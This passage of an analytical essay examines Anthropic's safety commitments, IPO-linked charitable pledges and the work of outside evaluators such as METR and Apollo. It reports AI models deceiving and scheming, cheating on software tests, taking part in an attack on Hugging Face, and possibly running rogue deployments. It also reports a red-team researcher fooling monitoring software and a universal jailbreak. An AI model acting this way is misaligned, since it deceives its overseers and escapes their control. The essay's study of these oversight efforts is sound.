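Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test of Anthropic's structure comes when the public benefit "becomes costly". The founders had faced such choices several times before the listing.

Anthropic had trained an early version of Claude by spring 2022, and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It explained in *Core Views on AI Safety* that it didn't want to speed up progress in AI. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. Without the delay, Anthropic might have had the industry's best-known product. The delay seems to have postponed the commercial race by a few months at most, because OpenAI started it anyway.

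In April 2026 Anthropic withheld another model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave selected companies and organisations access so they could repair their systems first. Withholding the model probably cost Anthropic less than the delay in 2022, because large companies were willing to pay for it and the news that it was too dangerous to release advertised its abilities.

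The dispute with the Pentagon is better evidence. In 2025 Anthropic signed a contract worth up to $200 million, with terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Dario Amodei refused, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit. Anthropic challenged the decision in court.

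The contract was small compared with Anthropic's revenue, which was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than 80 times the contract's maximum value. The label was much more dangerous, because it could stop defence contractors from using Claude in their military work and frighten away other customers. Anthropic also gained some public support, and its app rose to the top of Apple's download chart that weekend, but Amodei couldn't have counted on this when he refused.

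The refusal is the clearest case in which Anthropic's leaders acted differently from the leaders of OpenAI, xAI and Google under similar pressure. It showed that a lab could refuse and survive, although the military still got AI from the other three labs.

### Retreats from the Responsible Scaling Policy

The Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic introduced in September 2023, links a model's dangerous abilities to the safeguards it needs. It defined safety levels modelled on those used in biology laboratories. If a model reached a level before Anthropic had met that level's requirements, the company would pause training or delay the model until the safeguards were ready.

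The policy had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic applied the policy's third level for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. The company hadn't shown that the model could help people with basic scientific training make biological or chemical weapons, but it couldn't rule this out, and the policy required caution. Anthropic added filters against requests for help with these weapons and tightened its security.

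Shortly before that launch, however, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for the third level so that it no longer required protection against theft by some employees who already had access to the systems that handle the model. There may have been good technical reasons, because skilled insiders are very hard to stop. But outsiders have little reason to trust a company's next standard if it relaxed the last one just before having to meet it.

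Anthropic made a larger retreat in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards weren't ready. Co-founder Jared Kaplan told Time magazine that Anthropic wouldn't help anyone by stopping training while competitors continued. In its new policy, the company promised regular public risk reports and a published plan for safety work. It also kept a much narrower commitment to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

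Kaplan's argument is reasonable up to a point, but Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, and a promise made in advance is supposed to hold even when it becomes hard to keep. The new commitment also lets the founders decide whether its two conditions have been met, when they have strong commercial reasons to think that rivals are close behind.

No investor is known to have forced this change on the founders. This weakens the argument that safety-minded people should keep control of a lab so they can make the hard decisions. Voting control keeps shareholders from overriding the founders, but the founders can still drop a safety rule if they change their minds.

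The trust deserves little credit or blame for these decisions. Anthropic refused the Pentagon, adopted the new policy and decided to withhold Mythos before Narasimhan's appointment gave the trust's directors a majority. The trustees could advise the company, and the policy required Anthropic to consult them on changes, but the directors they had chosen couldn't yet outvote the rest of the board. The first fair test of the trust's majority will be a costly decision that the founders don't want to make.

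### Whether another strong lab helps

Critics of Anthropic's founding argue that it added another fast competitor to the AI race. Each strong lab gives the others a reason to hurry, since a model held back three months for more testing may be out of date when it is released. Anthropic has also become one of the biggest competitors, having raised $141 billion from investors by Mowshowitz's count. He describes its core plan as "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Its founders, who left OpenAI partly over safety, are therefore asking the public to fund the kind of progress that Christiano thinks could end in a permanent loss of human control.

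Defenders reply that OpenAI and Google would be racing anyway. If the founders had stayed at OpenAI, their skills would have made that lab stronger, and their objections would have mattered only as long as Altman tolerated them. Defenders can also point to Anthropic's influence on other labs. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework three months after Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind followed with a similar framework in 2024. Other labs might eventually have adopted similar policies anyway, since outside researchers had helped develop the idea, but Anthropic's example probably made it harder for them to call such policies impractical.

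The same influence can also weaken other labs' commitments. When the company best known for promising to pause gives up that promise, other labs can more easily say that nobody could be expected to keep one. By August 2026, OpenAI, rather than Anthropic, had delayed a model over its hacking abilities.

No one can directly measure how much Anthropic has sped up the AI race. It depends on whether the pressure Anthropic puts on rivals outweighs the effect of taking talented people away from them. In its early years, when Anthropic was small and held back Claude's release, the founders had a good case that it added little pressure. That case is much harder to make now that the company has $800 billion of computing commitments.

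The founders' best remaining argument is that they will use their position when it matters most, but the filing weakens that argument. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic is willing to let outside evaluators work inside the company but won't otherwise slow down on its own, because it thinks only an industry-wide slowdown would do any good. He also thinks the filing understates how much the company would sacrifice for safety. Companies write prospectuses to reassure investors, so the founders may be willing to do more than the filing suggests, but outsiders can't rely on that.

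If the labs or their governments agreed to slow down together, the founders' votes could be very useful. The head of an ordinary listed company who accepted a six-month pause might face a shareholder revolt. Anthropic's founders could accept a pause without asking other shareholders, as long as the company could still pay for its chips.

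## Turning Anthropic shares into charitable money

Anthropic's founders can give away most of their shares and still keep their majority of the votes. The investors who backed the company early because they worried about AI never had such control. They mainly had to decide what to do with shares that later became very valuable.

### What became of the early investors' shares

Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led Anthropic's second funding round, and FTX put in $500 million of the $580 million raised. According to Fortune (2025), Bankman-Fried also backed efforts to reduce the risk of AI wiping out humanity, so the stake looked like a future source of money for safety work. But FTX collapsed in 2022, Bankman-Fried went to prison for fraud, and the bankruptcy estate sold the shares to repay FTX's customers.

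The estate sold two thirds of the stake in March 2024 for $884 million. The crypto news site Unchained reports that the largest buyer was a company aligned with Mubadala, a sovereign wealth fund in the United Arab Emirates, and the second largest was the trading firm Jane Street. The estate collected $1.34 billion in total. The same shares would have been worth $43.3 billion at the end of Anthropic's first day on the stock market, 32 times what the estate collected, according to Basis Desk's *FTX Anthropic Stake Hits Implied $43.3B Post-IPO* (2026). Grigera Naón (2026) published an estimate consistent with this three days before the listing, in *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*. EconoTimes' *FTX Estate’s Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion* (2026) gives a much higher figure, but it doesn't account for the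 shares Anthropic has issued since 2024.

Giving the shares to a charity before FTX's collapse might not have saved them for safety work. FTX's charitable arm, the Future Fund, had promised grants to many nonprofits, and the estate clawed back grants after the collapse, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* Donations from Anthropic's employees don't carry this risk, because the employees earned their shares legitimately.

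Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's $124 million first round. He had backed DeepMind early and sat on its board. In 2023 he explained his approach in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*: "I want to displace money that doesn't care." A lab funded by worried investors would need less money from people who only wanted a profit. He had doubts about Anthropic even when he invested, because another lab might speed up the competition. He didn't take a board seat, but argued for giving one to Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, whom he trusted to represent his concerns.

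By the time of the interview, Tallinn thought "Plan A failed". An institute he co-founded had organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI research, and he was disappointed that Anthropic and other labs he had funded did not sign it. Anthropic replied that it never signs petitions. Tallinn still considered Anthropic the most safety-conscious lab, but he wasn't sure anyone should be building such systems. He did not announce any plans for his shares.

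Tallinn's strategy had little chance of working for long. The entire first round was less than 0.1% of the $141 billion Anthropic had raised by October 2026, so it displaced hardly any of the later money. Amazon and Google together now own about 28% of the company. Tallinn's money may have mattered more in 2021, when the founders had few other backers, but an investor without a board seat or a veto couldn't hold them to any commitment afterwards.

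Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz also took part in the first round, according to the EA Forum. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that in 2025 he and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit so that they would not profit from it personally. This is the clearest case of an early investor turning Anthropic shares into charitable money. But the couple have not named the nonprofit, so outsiders can't tell whether it has sold any shares or what it will fund.

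### What the listing made possible

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. The shares began trading the next day at $111.50, closed at $97.17 and had fallen to $87.64 by 23 November, according to Canelakes (2026) in *'Voluntary, revocable'*.

The listing raised almost nothing for charity. In *Anthropic After the IPO*, Zinner (2026) calculates that investors paid nearly $120 billion in the public offering and a private sale alongside it, but only about $2 billion went to existing shareholders. Anthropic kept about $117 billion after fees, and computing power is among the main things it plans to buy. Donors got a market price for their shares and a date after which they could sell them.

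The charitable money is supposed to come from a fund that Anthropic owns, from employees and from the founders:

| | Public Benefit Fund | Employees' pledges and matching | Founders' pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value at $83 a share | $70 billion | about $66 billion | $112 billion |
| Who chooses the recipients | Anthropic | Each employee | Each founder |
| When the shares can become cash | No timetable | Mostly from spring 2027 | Some from about May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |
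| Whether the promise binds | Anthropic has handed over the shares, but to a company it owns | Yes, once the shares reach a charity | No |
| Amount reserved for AI safety | None announced | None | None |

Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reports that, before the listing, Anthropic said it had dedicated roughly 20% of its shares to the public good. The total is nearly $250 billion.

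The 846.8 million shares that Anthropic put into the Public Benefit Fund carry no votes, according to *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* (Faisal, 2026). *Investing in the public benefit* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company set up the fund as a limited liability company, not a charity, so that it could switch between different forms of giving.

State attorneys general can hold a charity to its purpose, as they did with OpenAI's nonprofit. The drawback of the fund's flexibility is that Anthropic has not given anyone outside the company a comparable right over it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) points out that Anthropic announced the fund without disclosing who would oversee it or receive the money. Anthropic has since promised more details in the coming months. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could influence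 the fund only indirectly, through the directors it elects. Until the fund makes a grant, the $70 billion is still under the lab's control and can't count as outside money.

About half of Anthropic's staff have pledged shares to charity. Anthropic adds three shares for each one a longer-serving employee gives, and one for each share from a newer employee. Canelakes cites TechCrunch's estimates of $23 billion in pledges and $53 billion in matching at a share price of $95. That averages 2.3 matching shares per pledged share, so about two thirds of the pledged stock must qualify for the higher rate. The match gives employees a strong reason to keep their pledges, because someone on the higher rate who backed out of giving $1 million would cost charities $4 million.

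Anthropic pays the match in new non-voting shares, so its other shareholders bear the cost through a smaller claim on the company. Many employees will give through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity that let donors take the tax deduction immediately and recommend grants later. A donor can't take the money back, but no law sets a minimum annual payout, so the money could stay there for decades.

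Adam Nash, who runs one provider of these accounts, told Pollard that people who work in AI already see its effects and are giving now. David Callahan, the editor of Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people often give little at first, partly because they are busy. Anthropic's staff also have a financial reason to wait. In February 2026, when the company was worth $380 billion, it let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares, and would-be buyers reportedly struggled to find sellers. The company's value had roughly quadrupled by November, so those who kept their shares did well. Someone who expects the price to keep rising has a reason to postpone a grant every year.

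Anthropic's seven founders own about 1.69 billion shares, and have pledged 80% of them, or about 1.35 billion. In *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, Sataua (2026) valued the pledged shares at $79.4 billion in late October, using the latest private price. Three weeks later, the same shares were worth $112 billion.

In its filing, Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. A founder could drop the pledge next year without breaking any contract, or fulfill it by putting the shares into a private foundation that gives the money away slowly.

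### How little is promised to AI safety

Anthropic keeps its AI safety research in-house because the work also has commercial value. It suggests that the Public Benefit Fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly. The example it discusses most is help for workers whose jobs AI disrupts. Dario Amodei gave a similar reason for the founders' pledge in January 2026, when he warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society".

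These are important problems, but money for them would not pay anyone to test Anthropic's models. The company's other recent gifts are similar: $200 million for studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that helps nonprofits use AI, and $50 million for nonprofits in the San Francisco area. The gift closest to safety work is the $40 million that Anthropic gave in 2026 to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. That gift did not come from the fund, and Anthropic won't let the fund use its shares for lobbying or political donations.

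Employees are probably the best hope for safety groups. Many have ties to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the causes where donations do the most good. Its members have supported AI safety for years, but they also give to malaria prevention and animal welfare. If a tenth of the $66 billion from employees and the company's match went to safety, the field would get $6.6 billion. That tenth is only an illustration, since each employee decides separately.

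### What a falling share price would do

All of these promises are in shares, so their value changes every day. The Public Benefit Fund's 846.8 million shares were worth $70.3 billion at the offer price of $83 and $74.2 billion at $87.64. The fund had gained $3.9 billion since the pricing but lost $8.1 billion since the end of the first day's trading. Each $1 change in the share price changes the fund's value by about $850 million, nearly as much as the OpenAI Foundation approved in grants over eight months.

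The fund could also receive more shares if the price rises. Anthropic's board may add 2% of the company each time its value rises by 50% above a baseline. Canelakes, citing TechCrunch, puts the baseline at $83 a share, so the first increase could come at $124.50. The fund's present shares would then be worth $105 billion and the new shares about $42 billion, so a 50% rise in the share price could more than double the fund's value.

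These swings can determine whether a small nonprofit can pay its staff. Suppose a donor promised a testing group 100,000 shares when trading opened at $111.50. The group might have planned to spend $11.2 million, but by 23 November the shares would have sold for only $8.8 million. If it had already hired people because of the promise, it might have to lay some of them off. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a nonprofit that studies wild animal welfare, told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on one funder.

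Donors can reduce the risk by selling the shares and holding cash or a mix of investments, but they can't all do it at once. The pledged and matching shares and those in the fund come to about 3 billion, three times as many as Anthropic sold to the public in November. Selling that many within a few months would probably push the price down sharply.

One argument for keeping some of the shares is that Anthropic is likely to be worth most if AI advances very quickly, which is also when safety work may be most urgent. But a serious accident with an Anthropic model could lower the share price. The public would then want independent investigators, and donors who had kept their shares would have less money to pay them.

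### How the founders can give without losing control

The founders' special share carries votes but no claim on the company's value, so giving it up would raise nothing for charity. Founders can donate ordinary shares without affecting it, but to keep a say in how it votes, each must keep at least 2% of the ordinary shares they owned at the listing. That minimum averages about 4.8 million shares per founder, worth $400 million at the offer price. A founder who gave away 80% of the ordinary shares they owned at the listing would still have ten times the minimum.

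The founders would lose the ordinary votes attached to the shares they donate, though perhaps not all of those votes, since Amodei already has the right to vote shares owned by two charities. A founder who believes that control of the lab is essential for safety therefore has no reason to delay giving once the sale restrictions end.

Giving away shares could also help the founders use their control better. A founder who has given away most of their stake loses less money by delaying a model. But the full benefit comes only after the charities have sold the shares. If a delay lowered the share price by 5% while all the promised shares were still unsold, the charitable total would fall by more than $12 billion. A founder who cared about those charities might then hesitate to delay a model, for the same reason a director of the OpenAI Foundation might.

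### Whether Anthropic's critics could live on this money

A nonprofit that holds Anthropic shares has a direct financial reason to be lenient with the company. Suppose a testing group keeps $50 million of its reserves in the stock and finds a dangerous flaw in a new model. If publishing the finding lowered the share price by 10%, the group would lose $5 million. It can avoid this conflict of interest by selling the shares as soon as it receives them.

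A group that sells its donated Anthropic shares still depends on the company's value if it needs another donation next year from people who still own the stock. Anthropic's safety policy requires its outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. But Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the current version, has acknowledged that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. A group could own no Anthropic shares, satisfy the policy and still get most of its budget from Anthropic's staff.

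Safety organisations differ on taking money from AI companies and their staff. METR, which tests frontier models, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or the people it works with directly on major risk decisions. It has turned down other donations to protect its impartiality. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, accepts money from large labs. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had no published policy on gifts from employees of frontier labs. METR's approach is the safest for a group that judges Anthropic's models, but it requires enough other donors.

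Groups that want to stop frontier development may find it hardest to get this money. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". This is unproven, and a funder could also refuse because it thinks campaigning for a pause is a poor strategy. Moskovitz and Tuna, Coefficient's biggest backers, gave up their personal interest in the price of their Anthropic stake by moving it to a nonprofit. The nonprofit still benefits from price rises until it sells.

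Transformer is a small counterexample. Coefficient is its main funder, yet Transformer printed Elmore's accusation and discussed Coefficient's influence over the field. Transformer's publisher does not accept donations from frontier AI companies or their employees.

Employees could also let an independent grant-maker choose whom to fund. Longview Philanthropy and the Astralis Foundation already advise donors on AI safety, and Coefficient runs a fund that others can join. A testing group would then not need to please any particular Anthropic employee, but the grant-maker might if it had to ask the same people for more money every year. Its staff may also share the donors' views about which safety work is useful. Coefficient has admitted that it holds "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and has asked other funders to correct its blind spots.

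A better arrangement would be a single, irrevocable gift. The grant-maker would sell the shares on a fixed schedule, whatever the news about Anthropic, and a panel with no ties to the company would award grants lasting several years. With $1 billion invested elsewhere, the grant-maker could spend 5%, or $50 million, a year more or less indefinitely. A critic could publish a damaging report without affecting the money already in the fund. At the offer price, a gift of that size would require about 12 million shares, less than 1% of what the founders have pledged. They could begin it when their first shares become available, around May 2027.

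## What independent safety funding has achieved

Donors funded safety work outside the labs long before anyone could sell Anthropic shares on a stock exchange. That work should be judged like a board seat or a safety job at a lab, by which decisions changed and whether the labs would have made the same changes without it.

### Who pays for the work

The best running tally is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), compiled by Manifund, a small grant-making platform. Many of the bulletin's figures are estimates from public information.

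| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | not listed | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million |
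| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15 million | $40 million |
| Five smaller funders | about $17 million | about $53 million |
| Total | about $570 million | about $1.85 billion |

By this count, giving will more than triple from 2025 to 2026. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, supplied 72% of the 2025 total and should supply about 54% in 2026. Much of the fall comes from including $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, a figure that is a guess and covers more than AI safety. Without it, Coefficient's 2026 share would be 62%.

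The money comes from even fewer people than the list of funders suggests. Most of Coefficient's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Moskovitz also provided $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026, and Jaan Tallinn provided the other $34 million. Both men invested in Anthropic's first round, so two of its earliest backers now fund a good part of the work meant to check it. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* observed that AI's growing prominence had not yet brought in many new donors.

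A group that one of these funders turns down has few other sources of funding, and the funders care what their recipients say. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a grant recommendation because it objected to the researcher's public statements. So recipients of outside money aren't always free to speak, although in this case the funder was a philanthropist rather than a lab.

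Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and $352 million in August 2026 alone. But a commitment can take years to reach the recipient. For example, Coefficient promised Epoch AI $68 million over three years, and Epoch AI's published donor list shows $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026, almost exactly a third. Actual spending in 2026 will therefore be well below $1.85 billion.

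Public spending is harder to add up, because governments spread it over several agencies. Britain set aside an initial £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. The institute also runs the Alignment Project, a research fund of more than £27 million that includes money from companies and charities. In the United States, the military research agency DARPA runs AI Forge with the National Science Foundation. The programme offers universities about $1.5 million each for a year's work on controlling and understanding AI.

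### What the evaluators' findings changed

METR tests advanced AI agents to find out whether their developers might lose control of them. It depends on donations and turns down money from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free access to their models. Its operating budget in 2025 was around $8.2 million, according to Impala's *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 would have covered more than three and a half years of METR's budget at that level, though METR did not exist then.

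The clearest case of an outside finding that changed a product came from a government tester. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, experts at Britain's AI Security Institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards on practically any request. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI replied that it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. The institute did not get to test the final version properly. OpenAI was running similar tests and might have found the flaw itself, but it evidently hadn't done so before the institute did.

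METR's best-documented effect was on gpt-oss, a model that OpenAI released in August 2025 for anyone to download. A company can't withdraw or repair a model once people have copied it, so OpenAI first trained a version to be as harmful as possible, to learn what an attacker could do with it. METR (2025) reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. Several concerned ProtocolQA, the only one of four biology tests on which an earlier OpenAI model had not beaten the experts. A model's result on that test could therefore decide whether OpenAI classed it as highly dangerous. METR and other reviewers improved the evidence behind the release, but there is no sign that OpenAI would have decided differently without them.

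Similarly, METR's reviews made Anthropic's published safety arguments more honest, but Anthropic had already released the model they covered. METR (2026) reviewed the company's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. It found that the argument relied on a small staff survey, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because better evidence had appeared since the model's release, and it expected Anthropic to revise the text. Another METR review (2026) covered two successive versions of Anthropic's report on whether the same model might sabotage its users' work.

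In 2025, Anthropic hired Apollo Research, a British group that studies deception by AI models, to test an early version of Claude Opus 4, Fortune (2025) reported. Apollo advised Anthropic not to release that version because the model "schemes and deceives" at high rates, a finding quoted in a reader's comment on the forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*. Anthropic released a later version instead.

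Anthropic, rather than its outside testers, probably deserves most of the credit for this change. *Claude Opus 4*, a summary of the company's safety report, says that Anthropic already knew about the behaviour, blamed it on problems early in training and had fixed it by release. The forum reader also found it strange that Anthropic did not ask Apollo to test the finished model, since only such a test could have shown outsiders that the fix worked.

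In two other cases METR was right but little changed as a result. In May 2026 it concluded that AI agents inside the leading labs plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It thought the agents couldn't yet hide a large one, but that more robust deployments would become much more plausible within months. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that on 26 June METR published its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had caught cheating on software tasks at an unusually high rate. About three weeks later OpenAI detected the attack on Hugging Face, which involved GPT-5.6 Sol among other models.

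Cheating on a test is much less serious than breaking into another company, so OpenAI could reasonably have treated METR's result as a nuisance rather than an emergency. But METR had no power to make OpenAI investigate further. OpenAI's own safety staff had noticed a misbehaving agent in late May, and they didn't get the work stopped either.

### From a week of testing to a desk in the building

Labs decide who may test their unreleased models and for how long. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations, 12 of them done in partnership with the developer. The other three covered Chinese models that anyone could download.

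Outside testers often have little time to examine a model before its launch. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* reports that METR did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one week, and that Britain's institute got Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before the launch. A tester who finds a serious flaw late in such a week would have to ask the company to cancel a launch it has already prepared. The labs may also control what testers publish. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025, it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post.

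Even a long testing period at the end of development would miss some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face attack came from models still in development, so nobody testing a finished model could have caught it. A model may also behave well because it can tell it is being tested. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside the labs, with about the same access as employees.

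In spring 2026, a METR researcher spent several weeks at Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI agent. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. If Anthropic had also been monitoring the researcher's notes and brainstorming, it would have discovered the plan almost immediately. This is useful for a lab to know because current models do much of their planning in writing.

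In September, after the Hugging Face attack, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. The next month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work. The team has six members, with company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

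Their first results appeared on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. Anthropic may well be right, but readers have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see. That is better than having to trust Anthropic's judgement, as long as METR is independent.

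Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it isn't. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges also thinks METR has too few people, and notes that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove a supervisor for writing an unwelcome report. METR's funding rules address the concern about money, but the objection about access is much harder to answer without a law.

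OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo, the company Goodfire and the nonprofit research lab Transluce. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of Sam Altman's promise in September to match Anthropic.

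Donors deserve part of the credit for all this, because without them there would have been fewer people outside the labs who understood the problem and could be let in. The evaluators had argued for earlier and deeper access well before 2026, and METR had already completed a trial. But the labs opened up only after a public attack embarrassed one of them. Without it, the evaluators would probably still be getting a week or two of access before each launch.

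### Outside research that labs put to use

The most widely adopted idea from a donor-funded group may be basing a model's required safeguards on its measured abilities. METR says it prototyped this approach and that many developers have since adopted policies built on it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework both work this way.

Such policies have changed real decisions, including OpenAI's delay of GPT-6 Astra in August 2026. Outsiders had helped shape the rule, but Axios reported that the warning came from OpenAI's internal tests. How much credit METR's donors deserve for the delay is guesswork. Lab employees wrote the policies, and some of them would surely have thought of something similar. But the idea probably would have spread more slowly without a group outside the labs that was working on it and had no product to sell. METR also couldn't make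 the rules last. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

Apollo's tests for deception are easier to trace from a grant to their use in a lab. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* records a grant to help start the group, which opened in May 2023. Within six months, Apollo had prepared a demonstration for the British government's AI Safety Summit. It showed that a language model under pressure would strategically deceive the people it was working for (Apollo Research, 2024). The demonstration reached the press and a US Senate forum on AI.

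The labs then began asking for this kind of test. Anthropic hired Apollo to look for blind spots in its own assessment of Claude Opus 4, according to *Notes on Claude 4 System Card*. In a survey answer published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named Apollo and METR among the groups that provide an extra check on its models. By the time of GPT-5, OpenAI listed scheming, deception and undermining oversight among the subjects it had outsiders test. In November 2026, Apollo agreed to put six people inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.

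In three and a half years, Apollo's startup grant led to a regular role in the safety work of two frontier labs. Both labs had their own researchers studying deception and would probably have built tests for it eventually. Apollo seems to have brought those tests forward and given the public a second opinion. OpenAI relied on its own staff's tests when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, partly because the model was less honest about its work. Apollo's earlier findings may have made OpenAI take dishonesty more seriously, but no public evidence connects them to the decision.

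In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation with a separate team to build products, starting with software that monitors AI agents. It reported fast-growing demand for its research and tests. Revenue from customers lets a charitable grant support much more work, but selling to AI developers also gives a group a reason to keep them happy. METR avoids this incentive by refusing payment.

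### State laws and the outside auditors

Laws could solve the evaluators' biggest problem, which is that a lab can end their access. Three American states now have laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 goes further and is the first state law to require an independent audit of each large developer every year, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

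Groups that safety donors support played a visible part in California's SB 53. In 2024 the Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm co-sponsored SB 1047, a stricter bill that the legislature passed and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Newsom asked a panel of experts for advice, and in September 2025 he signed SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure. Its sponsors included Encode, the advocacy group that filed a court brief against OpenAI's restructuring. The campaigners kept the issue before the legislature for two years and supplied draft language, but Newsom decided how strict the law would be, and the companies' objections to SB 1047 had clearly influenced him.

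The 2026 incidents can't explain these laws, which makes it more likely that sustained advocacy mattered. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The Illinois legislature had already passed SB 315 when OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, and the governor signed it that month. The frameworks that California and New York require also closely resemble the voluntary policies that METR helped inspire, so lawmakers could ask for something the labs had already agreed to do.

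The laws are still fairly lenient. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, and Anthropic took in that much revenue about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A reporting deadline also helps only if a company recognises what it has seen. OpenAI missed the significance of the early signs before the Hugging Face attack, so the 15-day reporting period might never have started.

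The national commitment to outside auditors came about differently. On 29 September 2026, two months after the attack, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose voluntary promises included working with external auditors or evaluators. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). They also agreed to set up internal safety teams.

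Here the attack and presidential politics mattered most. The administration had shown little interest in what safety nonprofits wanted, and Amodei and Altman had already offered to let evaluators in. But the funded groups had made it practical to keep that promise. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) notes that its staff had contributed to a standard on the independence and access of outside evaluators. A company looking for an auditor in December could choose among several experienced teams.

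A company could also choose a different auditor. Anthropic already uses the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, alongside METR and the biosecurity group SecureBio. If donors had never funded METR or Apollo, the six companies could still have met the deadline by hiring consultants, so the donors' contribution depends on how thorough the audits are. That will be hard to judge at first, because the companies must hire their auditors by 31 December and the minimum standards for their internal controls aren't due until 31 January.

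### When a lab pays for the campaign

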